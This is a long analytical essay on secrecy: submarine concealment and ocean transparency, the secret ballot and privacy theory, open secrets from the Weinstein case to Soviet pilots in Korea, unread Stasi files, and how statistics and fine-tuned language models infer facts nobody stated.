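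The size of a sanctuary also mattered, because an attacker who knows the area knows where to aim. Hayes cites an estimate that the Soviet Union could destroy 17 American submarines with about 150 one-megaton warheads if it knew each submarine's position to within 15 nautical miles and the warheads arrived an hour later. That is one warhead for nearly every 500 square kilometers. At that rate, covering a sanctuary of 100,000 square kilometers would take about 200 warheads, and covering one of 3 million square kilometers would take about 6,000. Disclosing the zone is fairly safe if it is very large, but large zones are harder to patrol and interfere with more shipping.

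In March 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that both sides withdraw their missile submarines from their "extensive combat patrol areas" and restrict where they sailed. Unlike Garwin's plan, which would have kept the hunters out of certain waters, this would have confined the missile submarines themselves. The White House replied that confining its submarines would make them more vulnerable, and it called the proposal entirely self-serving. Hayes agrees that Moscow probably wanted mainly to move American missiles farther from Soviet shores, so that they would take longer to arrive.

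Hayes suggests a smaller bargain, which he calls half a sanctuary. The United States would keep its anti-submarine forces out of the Kara Sea and perhaps the northern Sea of Okhotsk but accept no limits on its own missile submarines. In return, the Soviet Union would make a concession on land-based missiles. He doubts that Moscow would concede much for safety in waters it could already defend.

Sanctuaries also raised problems with American allies. A Norwegian defense official feared that one in the Barents Sea would make it harder for Norway to take part in NATO surveillance and might give the Soviet Union a basis for claiming the oil and gas below. The United States was also pressing Japan to spend more on defense against the Soviet navy, and would have found it hard to explain why it was giving that navy a protected sea nearby.

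Other efforts to limit naval movements fared no better. The Naval Submarine League's *Zones of Peace* (1988) describes talks under President Carter about restricting both navies in the Indian Ocean, which broke off after the Soviet Union intervened in Ethiopia. The article treats a sanctuary proposal by the Soviet analyst Alexei Arbatov as probable disinformation, which suggests how American submariners viewed the idea. Moscow kept proposing sanctuaries, along with restrictions on exercises, shipping lanes and foreign bases. Lacy's *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (1991), a study for the RAND research organization, concludes that the Soviet Union never settled on a manageable list of requests and that the United States had too little to gain from talking. Lacy says that the sanctuaries in particular had not been thought through.

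The main obstacle to agreeing on sanctuaries was that the Soviets needed them more than the Americans did. American submarines were quiet and had open oceans to hide in, so a sanctuary offered them little protection and would have taken away a useful way to tie down Soviet forces. Soviet submarines were in more danger, but the Soviets had little to offer in return.

### Were limits on hunting necessary?

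By 1993, a senior Russian commander, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, had recently revived the call for zones free of submarine hunting. The Russian analyst Eugene Miasnikov had warned that if quiet American submarines could secretly follow Russia's missile boats, this could cause instability in a conflict. That year, a collision between an American and a Russian attack submarine off Murmansk prompted Linton Brooks, an American ambassador who had commanded a submarine, to argue that limits on submarine hunting were unnecessary and would not make anyone safer.

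Brooks thought they were wrongly applying to the sea an argument about missiles on land. An attacker could destroy every silo within the same hour, but no sensible planner would count on catching even most of Russia's missile submarines. If the United States began sinking them in a war, it would do so one at a time over days or weeks. No single loss would justify starting a nuclear war, and Russian leaders would have time to consider their options. Brooks added that peacetime American patrols near Russian waters reduced danger, because the United States learned from them what normal Russian behavior looked like.

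His point about gradual losses is the strongest part of the argument, but it weakens as losses mount. If Russia starts with ten boats, the first sinking leaves nine. With two left, the next sinking takes half of the force, and the government is close to the "use or lose" position that Brooks said would not arise. It might act well before then if it expected the losses to continue. It also might not know whether a silent boat had been sunk or was hiding.

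A navy can also threaten missile submarines without hunting them. Stefanick (1986) examined whether American plans to force Soviet attack submarines onto the defensive during a war in Europe would endanger Soviet missile submarines, and perhaps their bases. The same worry has returned with China. Stefanick's later paper cites advice that American leaders consider limiting operations against Chinese missile submarines, even if this somewhat reduces American conventional strength, because Chinese attack and missile submarines use overlapping waters.

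Some officers argue that the United States should instead hunt these boats more. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired Navy intelligence officer, told Congress that the Navy must follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch. Sinking a boat before it launched would save American cities. But a submarine close enough to stop a launch is also close enough to attack first, and China could not know which the American captain intended.

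Brooks was probably right that Russia was not about to lose its submarines in an afternoon, but his conclusion depends on that remaining true. If some method revealed all the submarines at sea at once, they could be targeted like missiles in silos, and his account of why silos are dangerous would apply to them too.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

Several groups expect submarines to lose their hiding place. The Australian National University's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) concludes that future technologies will make the oceans broadly transparent and that methods of avoiding detection will matter less. An article from City St George's, University of London describes satellite radars that pick up ripples and temperature differences above a moving submarine. It also describes quantum magnetometers, which could in theory detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field with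 far greater sensitivity than existing instruments. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* adds that thousands of robotic vessels could map the seabed and shadow submarines.

Much of this equipment has nothing to do with war. Mendenhall (2018), in *Fluid Foundations*, notes that climate research and other civilian uses increasingly drive improvements in ocean sensing. Navies therefore cannot stop the trend by agreeing among themselves. Mendenhall also treats transparency as a matter of degree that rises and falls over time, which seems better than picking a date on which the sea becomes transparent.

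In the most recent broad assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) is much more skeptical. He examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and artificial intelligence. Only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, in a way he calls "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

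Sonar software of this kind takes the fourth route to a fact, through fresh measurements. This is difficult because the sea is noisy and submarines are rare. Stefanick writes that a search can require thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a boat. A very sensitive detector produces more false alarms than its operators can handle, but a less sensitive one misses boats. Above a certain density of false alarms, the programs that link detections into a track can fail even with unlimited computing power. Better software can move these limits, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached the microphone.

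Submarines have also become so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. A warming ocean may make them even harder to hear. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports simulations in which the range of acoustic detection shrinks in most areas.

Stefanick goes further than Sanchez and argues that new technology will help the hider more than the hunter. A country can place fixed sensors in its own coastal waters, power them from shore and guard them with aircraft. A hunter has to bring its sensors across an ocean and keep them secret. By Stefanick's simple rule, if the defender's sensors are three times as likely to meet the hunter in a given period as the hunter is to meet the missile boat, the defender has a 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, chance of making the first detection. Adding sensors raises that chance. Even a hunter that finds its target can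 lose the advantage, because the missile boat can lead it past a line of microphones.

AI may follow the same pattern. Detection software learns from recordings and reliable records of which ships were there, and fixed sensors collect years of both from one place. Software can also generate false submarine sounds for decoys, although Stefanick expects this to be only a modest improvement on playing a recording through a loudspeaker. The US Defense Department cleared his paper for release in February 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. But Sanchez reached a similar conclusion two years later, and most of Stefanick's argument concerns noise, distance and deception, which better software does not remove.

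China's plans partly support this. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a "Transparent Ocean" program with five layers: seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software to combine their data. Chinese researchers have also tested a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone. Much of the system is still in development, and Horowitz considers full transparency unlikely because communicating under water is so hard, but he sees a clear threat over time to American submarines near China. The same sensors would help protect China's own missile submarines, as Stefanick predicts.

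Some of the disagreement is therefore about which submarines people mean. An attack submarine that enters the Taiwan Strait may soon be in much more danger than it is today, but a missile submarine in the open Pacific is a far harder target. Stefanick calculates that following American submarines there would take about 100,000 underwater drones, spaced 10 kilometers apart over 10 million square kilometers, so that one could always take over from another.

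On present evidence, Sanchez and Stefanick have the better case about missile submarines. They name the steps a hunter would have to complete, whereas predictions that the oceans will become transparent rest mostly on extrapolation from better sensors. But nobody can rule out a method that finds every submarine at once, and a navy that had one would hide it. CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence* warns that a country that only feels watched may prepare to use its weapons early or build more of them, even if the surveillance was meant for something else.

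### What has to stay hidden, and what can be open

But monitoring nuclear rivals can also be highly stabilizing, according to CSIS, an American think tank. It can confirm that a rival is not preparing to attack, and it makes agreements verifiable. The START II treaty of 1993, for example, would have limited the United States and Russia to 3,500 strategic warheads each, with no more than 1,750 on submarines. Such a limit does little to reassure a government that cannot count the other side's warheads, and that government may assume the worst and build more weapons.

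Keeping submarines hidden rarely conflicts with verifying an arms treaty, because the two depend on different facts. An attacker needs to know where each submarine is now. Treaty inspectors need to know how many there are, what type they are, and how many missiles and warheads they carry. They can check much of this in port, where the submarines are visible to satellites anyway. A country can therefore publish the size of its whole fleet and still have a second-strike force.

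Even a submarine's location becomes safe to reveal once the information is old enough. At 5 knots, a submarine can be anywhere within about 220 kilometers of where it was seen a day earlier, an area of roughly 155,000 square kilometers. At the estimated rate Hayes cites, an attacker would need more than 300 warheads to be sure of hitting it.

Singer (2017) uses this in a later version of the sanctuary idea. Each missile submarine would carry a sealed navigation device that occasionally, perhaps once a day, released just enough information to show that the boat had stayed out of forbidden waters. A drone could carry the message away from the boat before sending it. Singer's main concern is that several countries now have such submarines, and a country hit by a missile from the sea might not know whom to blame. If each country's boats kept to known zones, the victim could at least rule out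 some suspects. The device would have to be secure against both the boat's own government, which might want to falsify the location, and other governments, which might want to steal it. An agreement to limit submarine-hunting software could not be checked even this way, because software leaves no trace at a boundary.

Some facts fall between the two groups. Stefanick writes that tracking is easier when the hunter reliably knows how many submarines are in an area, so the number at sea in each region is more sensitive than the size of the fleet. Recordings of a particular boat's sound could help train software to recognize it. The time of departure may matter most, because a hunter waiting outside the port when the boat leaves does not have to search the ocean for it.

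## Privacy norms and open secrets

Navies use distance and noise to hide submarines. In ordinary life, facts more often stay hidden because rules limit who may look, ask or speak, or because finding out takes effort. These protections fail in different ways from a submarine's. They also raise a moral question that submarines mostly do not, because the people who keep silent are often not the ones harmed by the silence.

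### A secret that the voter cannot give away

In Chile before 1958, each party printed its own ballot papers. A farm worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper, so his employer could easily find out. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2006) explain why this gave landowners control of elections. Landowners could not watch how hard everyone worked, so they paid more than their workers could earn elsewhere. Workers who feared losing the extra pay kept working, and they could also be pressed to vote as the landowner wanted. Because he was already paying the extra wage, parties could buy votes more cheaply from him than from independent farmers one at a time.

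Suppose a worker would lose 300 pesos if the landowner fired him for his vote, and voting for the party he prefers is worth 30 pesos to him. He will vote as he likes only if the chance that the landowner finds out is below one in ten. If his family would also lose its home, bringing the total loss to 3,000 pesos, that chance has to be below one in a hundred. A ballot that is only fairly secret therefore gives little protection to the people with the most to lose.

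Nineteenth-century Europe had many ballots of that sort. In Germany, voters got their papers from the candidates or their agents, and a poor man could often get one only for the squire's choice. French ballots differed slightly in thickness, color and size, so officials could work out how people had voted and tell the local notables, who were often the voters' employers or landlords. France had no effective secret ballot until 1913. The system Australia first used in 1856 removes these clues because the government prints a single paper listing every candidate.

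Chile adopted a single official ballot paper in May 1958. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities with differing numbers of *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on a landowner's estate. The right-wing parties that landowners favored lost 16.2 percentage points where these workers were relatively few and 30.3 points where they were relatively numerous. In Colchagua, a province of large estates, the right fell from 70.2% of the vote to 22.5%.

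The difference between the two groups, 14.1 points, is only a rough measure of the votes that landowners had controlled, because the right was losing support everywhere, the electorate was growing, and a new Christian Democratic party was appealing strongly to rural voters. If that party did especially well among estate workers for reasons unrelated to the reform, it accounts for some of the difference. Baland and Robinson also had no record of how many *inquilinos* voted, so they repeated the analysis under several assumptions about who had registered. A follow-up study described in Bellemare's *Land and Politics* supports their explanation. It found that land prices fell by about 26% after the reform in the areas where *inquilinos* were common, as one would expect if buyers had previously been paying partly for control of the workers' votes.

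Ballot secrecy has to be compulsory, because voluntary secrecy would unravel, as silence about genetic risks does in insurance. Workers who had voted as a landowner wanted would gladly show him their marked ballots, and he could take a refusal as evidence of a vote against him. Election law therefore has to stop even willing voters from proving how they voted. Phone cameras in voting booths threaten the system because they make such proof possible.

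Under German employment law, an employer may not ask whether an applicant is pregnant, and if the employer asks anyway, she may lie. A right to refuse to answer would not protect her, because applicants who were not pregnant would answer, and the employer could infer pregnancy from a refusal.

Even a compulsory secret ballot leaves some facts exposed. If the 40 workers on an estate vote at their own polling station, and the station reports 40 votes for one party, the landowner knows how each of them voted. Officials can prevent this by counting the votes from several stations together. The ballot also does not hide who turned out, so someone can still pay opponents to stay at home.

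John Stuart Mill objected to the secret ballot because he considered the vote a trust, which a citizen should exercise in public. That is a good argument about members of parliament, who vote on behalf of others and whose votes are usually public. It is much weaker for a tenant farmer whose landlord can ruin him for voting the wrong way. David Ricardo had pointed out in 1824 that in such cases the landlord really has the vote.

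### Facts that belong in one setting

A voter's choice has to stay hidden from everyone, but people share most private facts freely with some and would be harmed if others knew them. Vivatropolis' *Invisible Walls and All-Seeing Eyes* gives the example of a person's taste in books. In a tolerant town, or one where the neighbors read the same things, nobody minds discussing it. But the same books could reveal deep religious commitment in a fiercely secular community, or atheism in a religious one.

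The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that each social setting has norms about how information should flow, and that a flow respects privacy when it follows them. Describing a flow means saying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Suppose a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she is depressed. The doctor can tell a specialist who will treat her without violating the norms of medicine, but telling the patient's employer would violate them, even though the fact is the same and she has already disclosed it once.

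The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other accounts of privacy, including some that define it as control over information about oneself and some that connect it with dignity or intimacy. The secret ballot is hard to explain under the control definition, because a voter with full control over information about their vote could sell that information. Nissenbaum's account can explain the secret ballot, since the terms for sharing information can include a ban on sharing it at all. In *Conceptualizing Privacy*, Solove doubts that privacy has a single essence and recommends starting from particular privacy problems.

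A theory that begins with existing norms risks approving bad ones. Many employers have discouraged their staff from discussing pay. A woman who earns less than the men doing the same job may then never find out, and the norm protects the employer who underpays her. Nissenbaum replies that existing norms get only the benefit of the doubt. A new flow of information can override them if it better serves the purposes of the setting and wider values such as fairness. Openness about pay could qualify. This reply is reasonable, but people who disagree about what a workplace is for will also disagree about which flows of information belong in it.

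Some also suspect that people who want privacy mostly want to hide something discreditable. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* distinguishes a pure interest in concealment, such as not wanting strangers to see one naked, from an instrumental one, which comes from fear that others will use the information. The suspicion concerns the instrumental interest. An applicant who conceals a conviction for theft, for example, may well be hiding something that a shopkeeper has good reason to want to know.

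But employers do not always use such facts well. *The calculus of ignorance* (Hills, 2022) reviews hiring research in which employers given more information about candidates, including their gender or ethnicity, often chose less qualified people. Hiding one fact does not always prevent this. An employer who may not ask about convictions might guess from an applicant's race or address, which would harm applicants who have none. Blinding an evaluator works best when it also hides clues to the missing fact, as the curtain at an orchestra audition does.

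### Protection that nobody designed

Some facts are open to anyone, yet almost nobody knows them. In 1989 the US Supreme Court allowed the FBI to withhold a man's criminal record from reporters, although much of the information in such records is public in scattered court and police files. The Court referred to the "practical obscurity" of those files, meaning that a fact in them is protected because finding it takes too much work.

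The work of searching court records protects people. Suppose an employer wants to look up 200 applicants in 50 courthouses, and each search takes two hours. The job would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year, so the employer will not do it. A database that covers all the courthouses cuts the job to minutes. The applicants then lose nearly all of their protection, even though the files are no more public than before.

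The same thing can happen to movements on a public road. Anyone could always follow a car, but no police force could follow every car. At a Supreme Court hearing on GPS trackers, described in The New York Review of Books, Justice Stephen Breyer observed that the government's theory would permit round-the-clock monitoring of every citizen's public movements. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the FBI could track the justices' own cars.

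Obscurity is fragile because nobody is responsible for protecting it. A navy notices when a rival improves its sonar, and an election official notices a camera in the booth. But a county that puts its court files online probably only wants to save people a trip. In Basu and Weibull's model, making information modestly easier to learn was enough to end an ignorance that had benefited everyone. AI that identifies strangers from photographs could make faces as easy to look up as online court files, and some laws now ban particular uses of AI.

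Obscurity also protects people unequally. A large company can pay for 100 hours of searching if it cares enough about one person, while a tenant cannot afford to find out whether a prospective landlord has a record of illegal evictions. The best response is to decide deliberately how hard records should be to search, so that people can defend or criticize the decision. A court could let people search for one named person but not copy its entire archive. Because other people depend on landlords and public officials, it could make their records easy to search.

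### Known but not acknowledged

Rose dies and leaves an unfairly large share of her money to her son Chet, who was not good to her and does not need it. Everyone in the family, including Chet, knows the will is unfair. They know that if anyone said so, he would make a scene and stop seeing them. So when Chet remarks on how fair the will is, his relative Amelia agrees, and the family keeps up the pretense for years, even when he is out of the room.

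In *The Structure of Open Secrets*, the philosopher Sam Berstler uses this case to define an open secret as a truth that most of a group jointly believe, combined with a social norm against acknowledging it. The norm is itself an open secret. Amelia may not say that the will is unfair, or that the family has agreed to keep quiet about it. If her cousin Gerald asks whether they can finally talk openly about the will, the norm requires her to answer that they already are.

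This differs from a silence in which people do not know what the others know. Suppose an accountant discovers that a company's chairman is stealing and writes separately to each of the five directors. All five know, but any director who speaks up may find herself alone. If the accountant instead sends one message with all five names at the top, the theft becomes common knowledge, and each director can plan knowing that the others know too.

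Chet's family is already in the position of the five directors after the shared message. Saying that the will is unfair would tell them nothing new, so it must do harm in some other way. Thomas Nagel, whose 1998 essay on concealment Berstler quotes, gives the most convincing explanation, which is that people have to respond together to what they openly acknowledge. Once someone says that the will is unfair, Chet has to defend himself and everyone else has to take a side. Nagel describes the result as "a direct collision" that intimate relationships would not survive. He also thinks this kind of reticence is not really dishonest, because everyone involved understands the convention.

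The same mechanism can protect an abuser. For years, many people in Hollywood knew that the producer Harvey Weinstein sexually harassed actresses, and writers put jokes about it into television comedies. Berstler accepts that people feared retaliation, but she argues that social norms also enforced the silence.

She imagines Ethan, a senior member of a production staff, who quietly steers women away from a predatory colleague named Russell at parties. Ethan cannot acknowledge what Russell does, so he cannot propose firing him for it. He also cannot easily share what he knows. If four colleagues have each heard about a different victim, each report might look like a misunderstanding on its own. Nobody can put the four together and see the pattern without breaking the norm.

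An open secrecy norm is also hard to change, because proposing to drop it violates it. Most other polite silences can be discussed openly. For example, a hiring committee that has agreed to disregard where candidates studied can reopen the agreement at its next meeting. A whistleblower whom Berstler quotes had offered to keep silent, resign or transfer if her boss would discuss the problem with her. He refused, and he would not discuss his refusal. Insiders may even come to value keeping an open secret, since it shows that they belong. "Open secrecy norms are often moral disasters," Berstler writes, as quoted in MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem*.

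She does not think they always are. In another of her cases, a colleague's gossip reveals to the whole office that a worker belongs to a harmless but mildly embarrassing subculture. The coworkers cannot unlearn this, but if they all act as though they did not know, and never mention that they are pretending, the worker regains at least some of the lost privacy.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

Governments sometimes treat each other as Chet's family treats him. During the Korean War, Soviet airmen secretly fought American pilots. In late 1951 and early 1952, American intelligence reported that a "de facto air war" was under way between the United Nations forces and the Soviet Union, but Washington said nothing publicly. The CIA believed that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and that they were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat (Winter-Levy, 2019, *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets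 Secret*). Later estimates put the number of Soviet personnel who served in air combat and anti-aircraft roles at 40,000 to 70,000, and according to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft. The story came out in the early 1990s, when former Soviet pilots gave interviews and archives opened (Arbitter, 2020, *Book Review*).

Exposing the Soviet Union would have been an obvious propaganda victory, but the political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and later in the book *Secret Wars* that American leaders gave it up to keep the war from spreading. If the public had learned that Soviet airmen were killing Americans, it might have demanded retaliation that neither government wanted. Secrecy also let the two governments signal their intentions to each other. By fighting in secret, Moscow showed that it cared enough to take part but was restrained enough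 to avoid an open challenge. Washington showed the same restraint by not exposing it. Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a theater to describe how the rivals moved the most dangerous part of the war backstage, where only they could see it.

Some secrets go unacknowledged even after the audience has found out. Newspapers reported widely on American support for the Afghan rebels in the 1980s, but the U.S. government still did not officially acknowledge it. Carson argues that even when the pretense fools nobody, a state can use it to signal to its rival that the war is to remain limited. Refusing to admit an act also has legal effects, according to an argument Winter-Levy cites, because the act then cannot count as evidence of the state practice from which customary international law develops.

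Carson studied 16 interventions and found that 12 matched the theory in both their outcome and how leaders made their decisions. Goddard (2020), in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduces three reviewers who admire the book but doubt how far its argument extends. John Schuessler points out that the great powers could tolerate losing the wars Carson studied, and he does not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Dan Reiter notes that secrecy limits the size of an intervention. China could not have driven American forces back from its border in 1950 with a force small enough to hide. Jessica Weeks suggests that authoritarian governments may take more risks and keep secrets more easily, in which case the type of government would explain part of what Carson attributes to fear of escalation.

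These criticisms narrow the theory, but the Korean case still supports it, because the records show that American officials knew and deliberately kept quiet. Nobody can show that disclosure would have led to a wider war, but officials facing a nuclear-armed rival had good reason not to risk it.

The more serious objection is about democracy. Americans elected a president in November 1952 while their government concealed a fact about the war that many voters would have thought decisive. Winter-Levy complains that Carson says too little about how to judge leaders who deceive the public to avoid a larger war.

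Korea also shows that an open secret breaks when someone states it publicly. Intelligence officers on both sides knew about the pilots for most of the war, and their knowledge did no damage, but a public statement would have. Keeping an open secret therefore takes restraint in speech, and preventing people from learning it is often neither possible nor necessary. Deleting such a fact from an AI system's training data would not help, since the people concerned already know it. The system instead needs to be careful about what it says and to whom. An assistant that helps Amelia sort out her grandmother's papers can safely take account of the unfair will, but if it summarizes the dispute in an email to the whole family, it states openly what none of them was willing to say.

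A widely used AI system blurs the line between private knowledge and public statement. One person who reads its answer learns something privately, but if millions of people ask the same question, and each knows that the others receive the same answer, the answers begin to work like an announcement. Outsiders were already making silence harder to maintain. Winter-Levy mentions Bellingcat, a group of researchers who apparently identified the Russian agents sent to poison a former spy in England. Two governments that agree to say nothing cannot bind everyone else who owns a smartphone or can buy satellite images.

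### The files that people left unread

The files of the East German secret police, the Stasi, can do damage even if only one person knows what is in them. By 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and about 200,000 unofficial collaborators, who might be a person's colleagues, friends or spouse. A law of December 1991 lets people apply to read what the Stasi collected about them. Joachim Gauck, the first head of the archive, argued that every victim should have that right, and his successors encouraged people to use it.

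Many people who suspect that the Stasi kept a file on them have not applied to see it. In *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022) report a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany as adults. Of these, 973 thought that the Stasi might have kept a file on them, but only 277 of them (28%) had applied to see it. The researchers estimate that the archive would have received about 5.25 million applications if everyone who suspected a file had applied. By the end of 2020 it had received 2.17 million.

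To find out why, they surveyed 134 people who believed they had a file and had decided not to read it. Participants could choose any number of 15 reasons.

| Reason for not reading the file | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant | 78.4% |
| A colleague may have been an informant | 58.2% |
| A friend or relative may have been an informant | 54.5% |
| It could affect my ability to trust people | 44.0% |
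| The application involves too much bureaucracy | 40.3% |
| The information may not be accurate | 29.1% |
| It could remind me of my own shameful behavior | 8.2% |

The most common answer, that the information was irrelevant, is misleading because all but one of the 105 people who gave it also gave other reasons, and 73 worried that someone close to them had been an informant. Longer interviews with another 22 people, averaging about two hours, help explain this. One man used the words "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times, meaning that the file could not change the past. He also said that knowing who had informed on him could haunt him for life and destroy friendships. Others had political reasons. One refused to "beg" the reunified German state for a file he considered his own.

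The paperwork raises doubt about whether this ignorance is deliberate, since someone who doesn't apply because the form is too tiresome has not exactly chosen not to know. Hertwig and Ellerbrock reply that applying is arguably easier than getting a passport, and that people who mentioned bureaucracy usually gave other reasons too. One man filled in the form more than once but never sent it, because he suspected his former partner and did not want to read that he was right.

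Both samples were volunteers who had answered appeals in the press, so the percentages do not describe everyone who left a file unread. The people surveyed had a median age of 65, and many were explaining a decision they had first made decades earlier. None of the interviewees reported severe oppression, such as imprisonment or physical abuse, and people who had suffered it may well feel differently. Roland Jahn, a dissident who later ran the archive, learned from his files that a tutor's report had led to his expulsion from university and that his lawyer had been an informant while Jahn was in prison. He said this knowledge helped him take back a life the Stasi had stolen.

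Some of those who refused may also have misjudged how reading the file would affect them. Nobody in the interviews considered that it might clear the person they suspected. Hills cites a similar finding about Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. Fewer than a quarter of people at risk choose to be tested, yet most who learn the result are happier than those who stay uncertain, even if the news is bad. This suggests that people's dread does not reliably predict how they will feel afterwards, though the comparison is not conclusive because people who expect to cope well may be more willing to take the test.

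Leaving a file unread also protects the informant. Hertwig and Ellerbrock were struck that no one in the interviews mentioned accountability, punishment or apology, although these were among the main reasons for opening the archive. Not reading may be sensible for each person who chooses it and still leave a society knowing less about its past than it should. The German arrangement limits this harm because one person's decision does not close the archive to others. Helmut Schmidt, a former West German chancellor, would have preferred the files to be burned. That would have spared the same friendships, but it would also have taken the choice away from Jahn.

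### Whose silence is it?

Two questions help to distinguish silences worth keeping from those that only protect the powerful. The first is whether the people harmed by the silence would accept it if someone explained it to them. The second is whether any one of them can still take the unspoken fact to somebody with the power to act on it.

The secret ballot does well on both. Landowners lose a hold over other people's votes that they had no right to, and voters lose the chance to sell their own. The rule is a public law that anyone may criticize, and a court can investigate fraud without learning how a particular person voted. In Chet's case, the relatives who keep the silence are the ones who lose money by it, and any of them could end it by speaking up at the next family dinner.

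The silence about Harvey Weinstein cannot be justified by the consent of the people it harmed. They were largely women who had not yet met him, and no one could have explained the silence to them without warning them. An employer's rule against discussing pay has a similar problem, since an underpaid worker cannot agree to overlook a difference she does not know about.

The Korean case is harder. Many Americans might have accepted the silence if they had understood the danger, but nobody could ask them without revealing the secret. A government in that position can always assume the public would have agreed, which makes the first question easy to abuse. The second is a better safeguard because outsiders can check the answer. A government can brief a legislative oversight committee in private and set a date for opening the records. A company can let employees report a colleague like Russell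 in confidence to someone outside his influence. Neither arrangement requires a public announcement, so the silence can continue where it is justified.

The law already distinguishes between kinds of ignorance in roughly this way. It keeps an employer from learning that an applicant is pregnant, because she would be harmed if he knew. But it does not excuse a manufacturer for failing to notice a defect that injures a customer, because in that case the ignorance led to the harm.

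## How AI systems infer what nobody told them

Hiding a fact does little good if other available facts imply it. An employer can use an applicant's address to guess whether they have a criminal conviction, and an AI system has far more information to work with. Some of this exposure is unavoidable, because anyone who publishes useful information also reveals things they did not mean to, at least to readers who already know certain other facts.

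### What an average reveals about one woman

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database, such as a census, that they could not have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this standard.

Her example is the height of a woman named Terry Gross. Suppose that her exact height is a sensitive secret and that the database lists the average height of women of each nationality. Someone has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which is of little use without knowing that average. If the database puts it at 5 feet 6 inches, that person can work out that she is 5 feet 4. This works even if her own record isn't in the database, so she could not have protected herself by refusing to take part.

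The general proof replaces the remark about Lithuanian women with a coded message. Suppose the secret is the number 4071, and a table of statistics contains four digits, 8356, that nobody could have predicted. An informant who knows both adds them digit by digit, dropping any tens, and gives an attacker the result, 2327. The attacker learns nothing from 2327 alone, because any secret could have produced it, but can recover 4071 once the table is published by subtracting 8356 the same way. This works whenever the table contains enough information that people could not have predicted, and a table without any such information would not be worth publishing. Blurring the figures slightly does not help, because the proof also covers attackers who see only approximate answers.

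Real attackers rarely have such an informant. The proof shows that some dangerous piece of outside knowledge always exists, not that anybody has it. Still, ordinary outside knowledge has often been enough. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recalls that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, and that researchers linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb using only a handful of each person's film preferences. When the US Census Bureau tested how much could be learned from its statistics, it reconstructed the location, sex, age and ethnicity of 46% of the population. By linking those records to commercial databases, it re-identified more than 52 million people, according to The Markup.

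Dwork responded by proposing a weaker guarantee, differential privacy. The publisher of the statistics adds random noise so that no single person's record changes the result much. Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, require that adding or removing one record multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where ε is a number the publisher chooses. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. An insurer who consults the statistics is then almost equally likely to turn a woman down whether or not her record is in the data.

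This protects people who contribute their data, but it does little to hide a fact that many records imply. For a group of k records, the guarantee weakens to a factor of e^(kε). If 100 documents each contain a hint about a submarine's patrols, the factor at the same ε is e^10, or about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. Gross's height also remains exposed, because the database exists to publish statistics like the Lithuanian average.

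### A city that no document named

A developer who deletes a secret from a model's training data has much the same problem as the owner of Dwork's database. The remaining text must still be useful for training, and parts of it may together imply the secret.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) was the first paper to show that a model can put such parts together during training. Earlier experiments had shown models acting on facts that their training documents stated outright. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements of distance, for example that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no document named it. Its distance from Sydney only places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney, but the circles given by its distances from several cities cross near only one point.

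All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not pick a nearby city as its answer. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorized. After training, they asked the model what City 50337 was, with none of the distances in the prompt. The model could answer that it was Paris. It could also name the city's country and choose a typical food from there.

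Paris was one of five hidden cities, with about 5,000 training examples for each, and finding them was one of five tasks.

| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between a hidden city and known ones | Which city it was | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a weighted coin | How heavily weighted it was | Low accuracy, but better than guessing |
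| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a hidden rule, such as "add 14" | The rule | Defined most of the simple rules, struggled with harder ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two hidden rules, with no names attached | Which two rules | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

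The coin task shows most clearly that the models were combining many examples. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The fine-tuned models seldom stated the right figure, but those trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers used this difference alone to sort 22 of 24 models correctly.

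Using two hidden facts together was harder. When the model had to apply one hidden rule and then another, it beat the baseline by only 6%.

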